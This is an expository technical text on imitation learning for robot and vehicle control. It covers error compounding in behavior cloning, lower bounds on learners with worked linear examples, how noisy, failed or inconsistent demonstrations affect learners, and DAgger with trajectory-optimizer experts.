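| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next p | 1.25p + 0.375q + u_p | −0.9375p + 0.375q + u_p |
| Next q | −0.375p + 0.5q + u_q | 0.5q + u_q |
| Expert's u_p | −1.25p − 0.375q | 0.9375p − 0.375q |
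| Expert's u_q | 0.375p | 0 |

Both systems are stable without any control, though in System 1 a deviation of 1 in p grows to about 1.6 after five steps before falling to 0.03 by step 50. Both systems are also stable under their own experts, and they behave identically there. In one step, p goes to 0 and q halves.

If every demonstration starts with p = 0, the formulas for both experts reduce to u_p = −0.375q and u_q = 0, the next p is 0, and the next q is 0.5q. The recordings from the two systems are therefore identical. More or longer demonstrations would not help distinguish the systems, because p stays at 0.

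A linear learner that matches this data must use

u_p = −0.375q + kp

with a gain k that the demonstrations leave completely open. (It also has an open gain from p to u_q, which has no influence on whether p grows.) Substituting this action gives a next p of (1.25 + k)p in system 1 and (k − 0.9375)p in system 2. To keep p from growing, system 1 needs a gain between −2.25 and −0.25, and system 2 needs one between about −0.06 and 1.94. These ranges don't overlap, so every choice fails in at least one system:

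| Learner's gain k | Growth of p per step in system 1 | Growth of p per step in system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.25 (expert 1) | 0 | 2.19 |
| −0.156 (best compromise) | 1.094 | 1.094 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 0.9375 (expert 2) | 2.19 | 0 |

The growth factors are absolute values. The compromise minimizes the larger of the two factors, but a deviation still grows about 88-fold in 50 steps in either system. Simchowitz and colleagues use a slightly smaller factor, 1 + μ/4 (1.0625 here), which is enough for their proof.

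In the row for k = 0, the learner's action doesn't depend on p, which might happen with a network if p was always zero in training. In system 1, this learner makes deviations grow by 25% per step, or about 70,000-fold in 50 steps, even though they would have died out if it had taken no action.

The reason is the interaction between p and q. Without control, a positive p in system 1 pushes q down through the term −0.375p, and a negative q then pulls p back through the term 0.375q. The expert cancels that second effect with its action −0.375q, which it can do safely because it also corrects p directly with −1.25p. Only the cancellation is visible in the demonstrations, so the learner copies it without the correction. The learner therefore removes the system's own way of recovering and does not replace it.

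A learner could avoid the danger by always outputting zero, which is stable in both systems. But then it would not be imitating the expert, whose actions along the q axis are visible in the data.

### Which learners must fail

The linear pair alone does not prove that errors compound, because a learner can copy the expert's action on the q axis exactly from a few demonstrations, and if it starts with p = 0 it stays there. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore add a second region of the state space, where half of the runs start. In this region the expert's action is a nonlinear function that the learner can only approximate. The expert's first action takes the system exactly to the origin, but the learner's approximation error leaves it with a small nonzero p. Because the learner does not know the gain, this error can then grow over time.

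Their Theorem 1 makes this precise. Let n be the number of demonstrations, k the number of inputs to the nonlinear function (no longer the gain), and s ≥ 2 a measure of how smooth that function is. For every such k and s there is a family of systems, all of them stable both with and without their experts, on which a suitable algorithm achieves an on-expert error of order n^(−s/k). Yet for every algorithm that returns a "simple" policy, the family contains a system with

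execution error ≥ c · min{ 1.05^T · n^(−s/k), 1/(ML²) }

Here c is a constant that depends on k and s, while L and M bound the slope and curvature of the learner's policy. The factor 1.05^T is about 11 at 50 steps, 130 at 100 and 17,000 at 200. If the on-expert error falls in proportion to 1/n, extending the horizon by 47 steps takes ten times as many demonstrations to keep the first term the same.

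A policy is *simple* if it chooses its action from the current state alone, its average action is a smooth function of that state, and any noise it adds has the same distribution everywhere. Simple policies include ordinary networks with smooth activations trained by behavior cloning, and policies that add Gaussian noise of fixed size. The bound applies however the learner uses the demonstrations, so it also covers inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the expert's objective, and offline reinforcement learning with a known cost function, provided neither can interact with the system any further.

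Policies that are not simple can escape from this particular construction. A one-dimensional system shows how:

x′ = 1.5x + u or x′ = −1.5x + u

The learner does not know which sign is right. Any fixed gain makes offsets grow by at least 50% per step for one of the two signs. But a policy that applies −1.5x at odd steps and +1.5x at even steps makes the right correction within two steps. At worst, the offset triples once, then drops to zero and stays there. A policy with memory could do something similar by inferring the sign from how the system responded to its last action. Simchowitz and colleagues see such policies as preliminary evidence that more complex policies have an advantage even when the expert is smooth and deterministic. The usual argument for complex policies is that demonstrations may contain several different strategies.

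Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on a four-dimensional version of the construction, using 8,192 demonstrations for each network and setting μ = 1/8 to slow the error growth. As the plain behavior cloning policy trained, its loss on held-out demonstrations fell but its performance when controlling the system got worse, so choosing a version by held-out loss alone would have selected the worst one. Purely random actions performed better than every trained policy. They caused larger errors at first, but the system's own stability kept those errors from accumulating. Among the trained policies, those that executed several actions before observing the state again avoided exponential error growth. Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee for this method when the chunks of actions are long enough and the system is stable without control.

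This experiment confirms that standard training does find the bad solutions that the theorem predicts. It does not show how common such systems are, because Simchowitz and colleagues designed this one to be hard. Theorem 1 is also a worst-case result. Each algorithm fails on some system in the family but may do well on the others. For example, a learner that happened to choose k = −1.25 would control system 1 very well.

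### Unstable systems

The escape routes depend on there being few possibilities to try, or on a system that forgives errors while the learner is trying them. Theorem 4 in the same work considers systems that are unstable without control, though still stable under their experts. For every algorithm that has only the demonstrations, there is then a system with

execution error ≥ c · min{ 2^T · n^(−s/k), 1 }

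This bound holds for any policy, including one that is random, changes abruptly or depends on the whole history of the run. An error that doubles at each step grows about a thousandfold in ten steps and about a millionfold in twenty.

Every method fails here because the demonstrations are consistent with several systems that require different corrections, and no way of processing the demonstrations can distinguish between those systems. If the system were stable, the learner could do nothing while it gathered evidence, but here the error doubles in the meantime and no action is known to be safe.

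However, the theorem only covers horizons up to ½e^{d/8}, where d is the number of state variables. To cover the 70 steps of the figure of eight, d would have to be at least 40, while Tagliabue and How's quadrotor model has 8. In low dimensions, a learner can sometimes succeed with tricks like alternating between two corrections. So the theorem doesn't prove that imitation must fail for an unstable system with few state variables, though a plain smooth network may still fail there, as the one-dimensional example with the unknown sign shows.

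### Demonstrations that cover the surroundings

Theorem 5 is the precise form of a result mentioned earlier, that plain behavior cloning avoids exponential growth, even in an unstable system, if the demonstrations are spread out in every direction. It requires the expert's states at every step after the first to have a *well-spread* distribution, which means a probability density that changes only gradually from one point to its neighbors. More exactly, the logarithm of the density may change at most in proportion to the distance, within a convex region that contains nearly all of the data. Let η be the small probability that a state lies outside that region or close to its edge. If the expert stabilizes the system and both policies are smooth, then for a small enough on-expert error

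execution error ≤ c · T · d · C²/(1 − ρ)² · (on-expert error + √η)

C and ρ are the stability constants of the system under the expert, and c depends on the size and curvature of the policies and on the number of dimensions.

The proof connects low on-expert error to the tube condition of Pfrommer and colleagues, which requires the learner to match the expert closely everywhere near the path. On-expert error normally doesn't measure how well the learner matches the expert off the path. But if the density changes gradually, the states around any typical state are nearly as common in the data as that state itself, so a learner that was badly wrong there would have a large on-expert error. Smoothness rules out sharp errors between the data points, so a low average error implies a low error throughout the tube.

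In the challenging pair, all the demonstrations near the origin lie on the line p = 0. Since none of them show deviations from that line, the learner's gain on such deviations can take any value there without raising its error on the expert's trajectories.

The linear dependence on T is the useful part of the result, but the formula is far too loose to make predictions for a real machine. With d = 8, T = 70, C = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the factor in front of the error is 2,240c, where c is at least 8.

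Simchowitz and colleagues acknowledge some tension between assuming well-spread states and assuming a deterministic expert. Such an expert cannot explore, and the spread from varied starting states soon fades. They note that it would be enough for the states from all time steps together to be well spread, though this adds a factor that grows polynomially with T. They also expect the result to extend to states from another well-spread source, labeled with the expert's actions, but leave the details to later work. Disturbing the expert during the demonstrations is one way to get such states, and Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee for this method.

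### When the dynamics are known

Theorems 1 and 4 assume that the learner does not know the dynamics, but anyone who has run a trajectory optimizer has a model f of them.

In the challenging pair, knowing f makes the problem easy. An engineer who knows that the machine is system 1 can choose any gain between −2.25 and −0.25 without seeing an example of a recovery, and even a poor choice in that range keeps p from growing. In general, if the learner considers only policies that stabilize the known system, the bound of C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the on-expert error applies, and that factor doesn't grow with the horizon.

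Simchowitz and colleagues caution that such a procedure may be computationally inefficient. For a network controlling a nonlinear system, proving incremental stability over the whole state space is hard. A more limited check is to compute A and B along the planned path, multiply the matrices A + BK̂ for the trained network together, and see whether deviations shrink over the run. This covers only small deviations, but it takes little computing time and needs only the model and the network. Simulating the learner from disturbed states tests larger deviations.

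The lower bounds also do not apply when the learner receives more than recorded state-action pairs. The learner could determine k immediately from the solver's gains or from a single query to the expert at a state with p ≠ 0.

If the true dynamics differ from the model f, a policy that is stable in simulation may not be stable in flight. The engineer then partly shares the learner's problem of not being able to tell two systems apart. How serious this is depends on how much the dynamics differ from f. Systems 1 and 2 respond to a deviation in p in opposite directions, and a model too crude to distinguish them would hardly have been accurate enough to plan with.

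## How noisy and failing human demonstrations differ

Human demonstrations have faults that an optimizer's trajectories mostly lack. Operators' hands slip, they hesitate or change their minds about the route, and some attempts fail. Some of these faults provide the examples of recovery that optimal trajectories leave out, while others teach the learner the wrong response, yet engineers often treat them all as low-quality data.

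### Four properties of a dataset

Four questions help predict how a set of demonstrations will affect a learner: which states the set covers, whether the recorded actions are right for their states, whether similar states get similar actions, and whether the demonstrations leave the path and then return to it. The table gives the usual answers for three sources of data.

| | Optimizer trajectories | Competent but noisy people | Failed attempts |
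|---|---|---|---|
| States covered | A thin set around the planned paths | A wider band around the usual paths | States far off the path, some of them beyond rescue |
| Recorded actions | Right, if the model is accurate | Roughly right, with slips | Wrong from some point onward |
| Similar actions in similar states | Usually, unless the solver switches between local optima | Less often, because people pause and vary their strategy | Rarely, when mixed with successful runs |
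| Recoveries | Few or none | Many small ones | Deviations without a return |

These are only tendencies, and both careful people and erratic planners are easy to find.

### Why slips can be useful

In the one-dimensional system x' = 1.1x + u, a perfect recording of the expert u = −0.6x from x = 0 did not determine the learner's gain. Suppose a person tries to follow the same rule but makes small random errors, so the executed action is −0.6x plus noise. The first error moves the system away from x = 0, and the next action includes a correction.

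If the slips are independent of each other, fitting a line through the 50 recorded pairs gives a gain of about −0.6, with a standard error of about 0.12. That is accurate enough, since any gain between −1.1 and −0.1 met the tolerance condition described earlier. The size of the slips doesn't affect this accuracy, because halving the slips halves both the spread of the states and the distortion of the recorded actions.

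Almost every recorded action in this dataset is slightly wrong, yet it teaches recovery and the perfect recording does not. The errors average out because they have nothing to do with the state in which they occur. (If the recording contained the intended actions instead, one pair with a nonzero offset would determine the gain exactly. That is the idea behind noise injection, where the experimenter adds the disturbance and therefore knows what the expert intended.)

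Persistent slips are more harmful. Suppose half of each slip carries over into the next step, as it might if the hand drifts slowly. A slip to the right moves the system to the right while the hand is still pushing that way, so in the recording, being on the right is associated with pushing right. Even with unlimited data, the fitted gain is −0.3, half the correct response. This learner still returns to the path, but in a system that needs stronger correction, the same bias could make the learner unstable.

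A constant error does not average out. A person who always pushes 0.1 too far to one side settles at an offset of 0.2, and so does a learner that copies them. More demonstrations by the same person only make the learner reproduce the error more precisely.

### Hesitation and failure

People also act differently in the same state for reasons that the state does not contain. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a demonstrator who stops to think before the next move. If the person waits for nine steps and then moves, the recording pairs practically the same state with "do nothing" nine times and with the right action once. A network trained to minimize squared error outputs the average, which is a tenth of the movement needed. None of the person's actions is a mistake, and they may complete the task perfectly.

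The problem with a failed attempt is the recorded actions. If a person starts one centimeter off the path in the one-dimensional system and never reacts, the offset grows to 1.17 meters after 50 steps, and the recording covers many states that the optimizer's trajectories never reach. But every recorded action is zero, so the learner fits a gain of zero. This is worse than the recording from x = 0, which is at least consistent with the correct gain.

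The states from a failed run are still useful if they can be paired with the right actions. An MPC expert can often compute these actions afterward, and a person who takes over from a failing robot provides them immediately. Parts of the run may also be usable as they are. An operator who carries a can correctly for eight seconds and drops it in the ninth has recorded mostly good actions.

### Filtering bad labels and adding new states

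When some recorded actions are wrong, it makes sense to remove them or give them less weight. Wang, Du and Xu (2023) do this in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, assuming that only some of the demonstrations are optimal, without knowing which or how many. In *adversarial imitation learning*, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the learner's runs from the demonstrations, while the learner trains to produce runs that the discriminator mistakes for demonstrations. During training, the paper's method repeatedly selects demonstrations that match the learner's current behavior, aiming to move toward the optimal ones as the learner improves.

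Filtering can't improve an optimizer's recording, because fifty copies of (0, 0) still give (0, 0) however they are weighted. That dataset needs new states with correct actions. For a person who always pushes 0.1 too far, new states would not help if the same person chose the actions, because those actions would have the same error.

Filtering demonstrations can remove recoveries. A run with a slip and a correction usually takes longer than a clean run, so an engineer who keeps only the fastest runs may discard the most informative ones.

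### A driver who stayed in the center

ALVINN, a road-following network, shows how careful human driving can cause the same problem as an optimizer. It steered a converted van using a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, and its first version did not learn from a human driver. Its developers generated 1,200 artificial road images from many positions and angles, and labeled each with the curve that would bring the van to the center of the road seven meters ahead. This data included recoveries because the labeling rule gave a steering direction for any position.

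Generating the images took about six hours of computing, though, and the network performed poorly on real roads with sharper curves than those in the images. Learning from a human driver would avoid both problems, but in *ALVINN*, presented in 1988, Pomerleau already warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough. The training examples would also have to include returning to the center of the road after a mistake.

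Pomerleau, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), solved this by editing the images. For every camera image recorded while a person drove, software created 14 more, shifted sideways by up to 1.25 meters and rotated by up to six degrees, so that the van seemed out of position. A simple steering model then adjusted the driver's command for each new image so that it would steer the van from its apparent position to the point the driver had been heading for.

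For example, suppose the driver is going straight and the aiming point is seven meters ahead. If the software shifts the view one meter to the right, an arc to the left with a radius of 25 meters leads back to that point. The driver never had to leave the center of the road. The method needs the camera's exact position and a model of how steering moves the vehicle, but a crude model is enough for a van that drives at no more than 20 miles per hour.

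*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) describes the separate treatment that bad labels needed. The network trained on a changing set of 200 images, and each cycle replaced 15 of them. Replacing the ten images with the lowest error kept long straight stretches from dominating the set. The other five were chosen at random, which gradually removed the driver's occasional wrong steering commands. Without the random replacements, those commands would have accumulated, because the network fits them poorly and they would rarely be among the ten with the lowest error.

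The network learned to follow a road in about five minutes of human driving. None of the three papers compares training with and without the altered views, so it's unclear how much the views contributed.

### An erratic planner

A planning algorithm can be less consistent than a person. In *Should We Learn Contact-Rich Manipulation Policies from Sampling-Based Planners?*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared two planners as sources of demonstrations. Two simulated robot arms had to rotate a 60-centimeter-wide cylinder by 180 degrees, which required letting go and grasping it again several times.

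One planner used a *rapidly exploring random tree*, which repeatedly picks a random intermediate goal and extends the nearest branch of a tree of reachable states toward it, until a branch reaches the final goal. The other, greedy planner always moved the cylinder toward the final goal and chose a new grasp only when an arm reached a joint limit. Both planners computed the individual movements by solving the same small optimization problem.

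Zhu and colleagues wanted to know how much the actions varied in similar situations. They could not compute this directly, so they measured the effects of the actions. They divided the plane into squares of five by five centimeters and sorted the cylinder's movements in each square into 16 directions. They also sorted its rotation into clockwise, counterclockwise and none. With B classes and p_b as the share of movements in class b, the entropy is

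H = −Σ p_b log_B p_b

The entropy is 0 if the cylinder always moves the same way from a given square, and 1 if all the classes are equally common. The random-tree planner had higher entropy in most squares.

Two other measures showed the same pattern. The random-tree planner's progress toward the goal between consecutive grasps varied more, and sometimes it moved the cylinder away from the goal. Zhu and colleagues also divided each run into 25 time intervals and computed the entropy of whether a new grasp occurred in each. For the random-tree planner, this entropy stayed close to 1 for most of the run, which means a new grasp was about as likely as not.

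They then trained the same kind of diffusion policy on each planner's demonstrations and tested it from 100 random starting positions:

| Demonstrations | Success with random-tree data | Success with greedy data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 99% |
| 500 | 63% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 84% | 100% |

A hundred consistent demonstrations worked better than 5,000 inconsistent ones. (The drop from 88% to 84% could easily be chance.) The random-tree data covered slightly more of the state space, so coverage alone does not explain the results. Diffusion policies can represent several actions for one state, but Zhu and colleagues argue that a rarely visited state has too few examples for the policy to learn which actions belong there.

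The greedy planner also took more direct routes, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of consistency. Still, the result fits *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023), which argues against judging datasets by state diversity alone. It proposes two other properties. *Action divergence* is the mismatch between the learner's and the expert's actions, and *transition diversity* is the variation in what happens after a given action in a given state. More diverse states can increase action divergence. In the paper's experiments, more transition diversity improved performance until the data became too sparse, which is roughly what the one-dimensional example would suggest about slips. The paper also notes that data quality is hard to measure comprehensively for real-world datasets.

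Consistent demonstrations can still lack recoveries, as a harder task in Zhu and colleagues' study shows. A robot hand had to turn a cube to a desired orientation, and the planner built each demonstration largely from a small set of precomputed movements. On the real hand, the policy succeeded in 15 of 24 trials in both an easier and a harder version of the task. It failed most often because the cube landed in a position missing from the training data and the policy could not recover. Using the planner to label those positions with correct actions was not practical, because it could not find solutions from arbitrary configurations. An algorithmic expert therefore cannot always provide actions for new states.

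### People as guides for an optimizer

Human demonstrations and trajectory optimization can also make up for each other's weaknesses. In tasks with many contacts, an optimizer depends heavily on its starting guess, and a person can provide a good one. Yang, Suh and colleagues (2025) built a training method on this in *Physics-Driven Data Generation for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Trajectory Optimization*. They chose human demonstrations partly because these had low entropy, whereas data from sampling-based planners had been too erratic.

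A person wearing a virtual reality headset moved a simulated cube with their fingers. Collecting 24 demonstrations took about seven minutes. Software then translated the finger movements into movements of a robot hand or a pair of robot arms. The translated demonstrations looked plausible, but when Yang and colleagues replayed all 24 without corrections, only four to six succeeded, depending on the robot.

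A trajectory optimizer then repaired them. It looked for states x_t and actions u_t that stay close to the translated human motion x̂_t while obeying the dynamics and avoiding collisions:

minimize Σ ( ‖x_t − x̂_t‖²_Q + ‖u_t‖²_R ) + ‖x_T − x̂_T‖²_{Q_T}

The matrices Q, R and Q_T set the weights. The person decides roughly where and when to touch the object, and the optimizer finds movements that work with the robot's actual size, strength and speed. Yang and colleagues solved the problem repeatedly with different starting positions, object sizes, masses and friction. Between 72% and 82% of the 3,000 attempts per robot succeeded, which gave them thousands of trajectories from 24 demonstrations.

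In simulation, policies trained on the original demonstrations succeeded in 21% of runs with the robot hand, while the best policy trained on the optimized data succeeded in 81%. The same comparison gave 56% and 92% with one pair of arms, and 29% and 88% with another. On a real pair of arms, the policy trained on the original demonstrations succeeded in 6 of 23 trials, compared with 17 for a policy trained on 500 optimized trajectories and 16 for one trained on 1,000.

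The new policies more often regained contact after missing the object, even though the optimizer was not designed to demonstrate missed contacts. Yang and colleagues attribute the wider coverage and smoother policies to the diverse states in the generated data. Locally optimal trajectories can therefore support some recovery if they start from enough different conditions. But the policies still struggled in states far from the demonstrations, such as after a catastrophic failure.

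The comparison does not show which change mattered most, because the optimized datasets were at least 20 times as large as the original and also contained actions better suited to the robots. A fairer test of the optimizer would compare it with 500 human demonstrations, but the method is meant to avoid the work of collecting that many.

### Direct comparisons of human and machine data

The best-known comparison is robomimic, a set of robot manipulation tasks and datasets published in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021). People controlled the robots remotely. For each task, one experienced operator provided 200 demonstrations and six operators of varying skill provided another 300. Two of the easier tasks also have machine-generated data from a reinforcement learning agent at several stages of its training.

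Mandlekar and colleagues trained plain behavior cloning, a recurrent version whose network remembers earlier observations, and several *offline reinforcement learning* methods. These learn from recordings that include rewards and try to estimate which actions lead to more reward later, without trying anything out. On a task where the robot moves a can from one bin to another, the success rates were as follows (BCQ is one of the offline reinforcement learning methods):

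| Source of data | Behavior cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning agent, mixed stages | 65% | 69% | 75% |
| One experienced person | 95% | 100% | 89% |
| Six people of varying skill | 86% | 100% | 63% |

Behavior cloning did much better with human data than with machine data. This result is weak evidence about optimizers, because the machine data included runs by partly trained agents and contained many poor actions. "Machine-generated" data can range from near-perfect trajectories to the failed attempts of an agent that has barely begun to learn.

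Mandlekar and colleagues point out that people may act on more than what they currently observe, including their own earlier actions. Their actions would then seem inconsistent given only the current state, which is all that plain cloning uses. This may explain why memory helped on a task in which two arms hand over a hammer. With the experienced operator's data, plain cloning succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 71% for the version with memory. But on the most difficult task, hanging a tool on a frame, plain cloning did better when both networks received exact object positions.

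Robomimic also provides a rough test of filtering out worse demonstrations. Mandlekar and colleagues took 100 demonstrations by the two best operators and added 100 by the two worst, whose runs took longer. Plain cloning's success rate fell from 83% to 76% on the can task and from 59% to 47% on a task that required placing a square nut on a rod. Cloning with memory improved from 99% to 100% on the can task and from 66% to 73% on the nut task. Discarding the worse operators' demonstrations would have helped the first learner and harmed the second. The second learner's gain might come from recoveries in the longer runs, or from having twice as much data.

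Deliberate failures were difficult for every method. For each of 100 starting positions, one operator recorded one successful run and one in which they threw the can outside the bin. A learner that copied this mixture perfectly would succeed half the time. Plain cloning succeeded 64% of the time and cloning with memory 70%. BCQ also had the rewards, which should have helped it identify the runs to avoid, but it succeeded only 45% of the time.

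Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) found in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* that policies trained by offline reinforcement learning on sufficiently noisy data can outperform behavior cloning on expert data, especially in long tasks. This is probably because noisy data shows the results of different actions in similar states, whereas a consistent expert never tries the alternatives. The lower bounds of Simchowitz and colleagues do not rule out this advantage, because they assume the training data consists of recordings of the expert's own runs.

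The two studies are easier to reconcile if random noise differs from human variation. In Mandlekar and colleagues' experiments, BCQ did well on the machine-generated mixture, where each agent chose its actions from the current state, but poorly on most of the human data. They suggest combining estimates of future reward with memory, since the only method they tested that did so scored slightly higher than the others on the deliberate failures, at 75%.

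Orsini and colleagues compared human and machine demonstrations in adversarial imitation, using two tasks in which a simulated hand opens a door or hammers in a nail. With demonstrations from a reinforcement learning agent, showing the discriminator the actions as well as the states usually helped, but with human demonstrations, leaving the actions out worked better. Smaller discriminators and more protection against overfitting also worked better with human data.

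Orsini and colleagues conclude that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones when testing imitation methods, but they caution that two tasks are not enough for general conclusions. The human demonstrators could stop whenever they considered the task finished, while the learner always had to act for 200 steps. Some of the hammering demonstrations also probably failed. In adversarial imitation, the learner practices in the environment, so these results do not directly measure the compounding errors of behavior cloning.

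Most of this evidence is several years old, and policies have changed since, but the datasets remain in use. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026), which presents an offline reinforcement learning method, uses 900 robomimic demonstrations by the six operators. The results of Zhu and colleagues also suggest that inconsistent demonstrations can still harm newer policies.

### Separating optimality from coverage

None of these studies varies how good the demonstrator is while holding the covered states fixed. Robomimic's better and worse operators visit different states, and its pairs of successes and failures start in the same position but diverge later. Zhu and colleagues come fairly close, since their two planners had similar coverage, but they mainly varied consistency.

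Such an experiment would be simple to run in simulation. An engineer could choose a set of states, label it once with an optimizer's actions and once with those of a mediocre but stable controller, and train the same network on each version. Repeating this with a narrower set of states would show how optimality and coverage interact. The two sets of labels would have to be equally consistent, or the experiment would have the same problem as the comparison of planners.

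In the one-dimensional system, the two sets of labels could be −0.6x and −0.2x. If the training data covers a range of offsets, a learner trained on either set returns to the path, and the better labels only bring it back faster. Label quality may matter more in a task with many contacts, because a mediocre action can lose the object.

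## Asking the expert about the learner's own states

An obvious remedy for missing recovery data is to let the learner act, see which states it reaches, and ask the expert what to do there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) turned this idea into DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. One of their tests used a near-optimal planner as the expert for the video game Super Mario Bros., so researchers have combined DAgger with planners from the start.

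### The algorithm

DAgger repeats four steps in each round i:

1. A mixture of the expert and the current learner controls the system for T steps. At each step, the expert chooses the action with probability β_i, and otherwise the learner does.
2. The expert labels every state in these runs with the action it would take there, even where the learner was in control.
3. The engineer adds the new pairs to the data from all earlier rounds.
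4. A new learner trains on the whole dataset.

At the end, the engineer keeps the learner that does best in validation, which may not be the last one.

In the first round β is usually 1, so that round is ordinary behavior cloning. The simplest version sets β to 0 in all later rounds, and Ross and colleagues found this often works best. Reducing β gradually can also make sense, because early learners make many mistakes and collect states that a better learner would never visit.

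In the one-dimensional system x' = 1.1x + u, a first round from x = 0 leaves the learner with a gain of 0. If its output is also wrong by one millimeter per step, it drifts 1.16 meters off the path in the second round, and the expert labels every state it visits with −0.6x. Any one of those labels determines the correct gain. If the learner had stayed exactly on the path, the second round would have added nothing, and the learner would still be unable to correct for gusts absent from the training runs.

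Two earlier methods by Ross and Bagnell also trained on the learner's own states, but they were awkward to use. One trained a separate policy for every time step, each on the states that the earlier policies produced. For the figure of eight, that would mean 70 policies. The other ended with a random mixture of policies, some worse than others. DAgger instead produces a single deterministic policy.

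### The guarantee

The quadratic bound for behavior cloning, eT², assumes that the learner incurs the maximum cost at every step after its first mistake. DAgger collects data on the states the learner reaches after mistakes, which allows a better bound. Now let e be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert on the states the learner itself visits, averaged over the run. Let m be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterward.

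To compare the two policies, imagine a series of runs. The expert controls the whole of the first run. In the next one, the learner takes the first step and the expert takes the rest, then the learner takes the first two steps, and so on until it takes all T. Neighboring runs differ in a single decision. If the learner agrees with the expert on that decision, the expected cost stays the same, and otherwise it rises by at most m. Adding up the T differences gives

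learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + m · T · e

With e = 0.001, the bounds on the extra cost are:

| | T = 100 | T = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning, eT² | 10 | 40 |
| DAgger, m = 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| DAgger, m = 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| DAgger, m = T | 10 | 40 |

The road beside a ditch has m = 1, because the expert can drive out in one step. With a cliff instead of a ditch, m can be as large as T. Nobody can recover from the fall, so labels for states at the bottom are useless, and the bound is no better than the one for behavior cloning. Ross and colleagues point out that m stays small if the expert gets back to its usual states within a few steps.

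The table is a little unfair to behavior cloning, since the two error rates refer to different states. A DAgger learner has to be right in a wider range of situations, so the same network may well have a higher e with DAgger than with behavior cloning.

The formula applies to any policy with a low error rate on its own states, and DAgger is a way to find one. Ross and colleagues prove that after roughly mT rounds, at least one of the policies it trains has an extra cost of at most m · T · e_N plus a constant. Here e_N is the error of the single policy that best fits the states from all the rounds, so the guarantee is useful only if some policy the learner can represent fits the aggregated labels. If the labels contradict each other, or depend on something the learner can't observe, e_N stays high however many rounds are run.

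The theorem's other conditions also make it only a rough guide to practice. It assumes unlimited runs per round and a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't normally have. With only a few runs per round, the version for general costs needs a number of rounds that grows with m²T², on the order of 10,000 for m = 1 and T = 100. The locomotion experiments described below used ten rounds.

### Continuous actions

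For continuous actions, the bound has to use the size of the disagreement instead of its frequency, as it did for behavior cloning. *Deep Drone Acrobatics* (Kaufmann, Loquercio et al., 2020) uses a bound in which the learner's extra cost is at most a constant times the average distance between its actions and the expert's, again measured on the learner's own states. The constant depends on how smooth the expert's actions are.

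The one-dimensional system shows why it matters where the engineer measures the error. Suppose the learner's action is within s of the expert's at every state the learner reaches. From an offset of x, the next offset is then 0.5x plus an error of at most s, so a learner that starts on the path never gets further than 2s from it. The growth factor is the expert's 0.5, whatever the learner's own gain, because the error measured here, unlike on-expert error, includes any wrong reaction to a deviation.

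### An expert that is always available

DAgger needs many labels, and they are hard for a person to give. Few pilots could look at a still image of a tilted quadrotor and name the right thrust. An optimizer can compute it for any state that the simulator can represent.

Kaufmann and colleagues used this approach to teach a quadrotor acrobatics such as the barrel roll. Their expert was an MPC controller that tracked a reference trajectory and received the exact state from the simulator. The learner received the same reference but, instead of the exact state, only a history of onboard measurements, consisting of points tracked across camera images and inertial sensor readings. From these it computed the total thrust and rotation rates. In each round, the learner flew, the MPC controller labeled the states the learner reached, and the learner trained on all the data collected so far.

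They saw two obstacles to doing this with a real aircraft: the expert would not have had the exact state, and a half-trained learner could have destroyed the machine. (To prevent such damage, another method, PLATO, keeps an adapted optimizer in control during training.) Training in simulation avoids both problems, but simulated camera images differ from real ones, so the learner received tracked points instead of raw images. The finished policy flew three maneuvers on a physical quadrotor, at accelerations of up to 3g, without further training.

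### The price of a label

A stored action sequence can't label new states, so the engineer has to solve the problem again from each one. If the solver also returned feedback gains and the new state is close to the planned trajectory, the engineer can apply the feedback rule instead.

The computing time needed to solve again varies widely. Tagliabue and How's path-following MPC needed 8.4 milliseconds per action, so labeling all 70 states of a figure of eight would take about 0.6 seconds. DiffuSolve's quadrotor trajectories each took about 72 seconds of processor core time. At that rate, labeling 70 states would take about 84 minutes of core time.

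Engineers can reduce computation by labeling fewer states or by accepting less exact solutions. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, tried the second approach on a scheduling problem, assigning arriving patients to physicians. They let their solver stop once its solution was within 2% of the optimum. This roughly halved the computation, and the results were about as good as with near-optimal demonstrations. Trajectory optimizers for robots rarely measure how far a solution is from the optimum, so it is harder to know when stopping early is safe.

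For some states, the optimizer finds no solution. A quadrotor flying too fast and too close to a wall may have no trajectory that avoids it. Leaving such a state out of the dataset does little harm, since no label could have saved the aircraft. Leaving a state out does more harm when a recovery exists but the optimizer fails to find it, which can happen when the starting guess is far from any solution. These failures are likely to be most common in difficult states far from the path, and skipping those states leaves the learner without labels where it most needs them.

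### Two answers for the same state

When a quadrotor approaches a pillar head-on, the side it passes on can depend on the solver's starting guess. If the solver labels one state with five degrees of tilt to the left and a nearly identical state with five degrees to the right, a network that minimizes squared error learns to fly straight at the pillar.

Even a perfect global optimizer has to switch from one side of the pillar to the other somewhere, so its policy has a jump that a smooth network can only approximate. But it always returns the same route for the same state, unless the two routes are equally good, while a local solver can return either route throughout a region around the pillar.

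DAgger can make this problem worse. Demonstrations that pass the pillar on one side or the other contain almost no states in the middle. A learner that averages them flies into the middle, and the next round adds many states there with conflicting labels.

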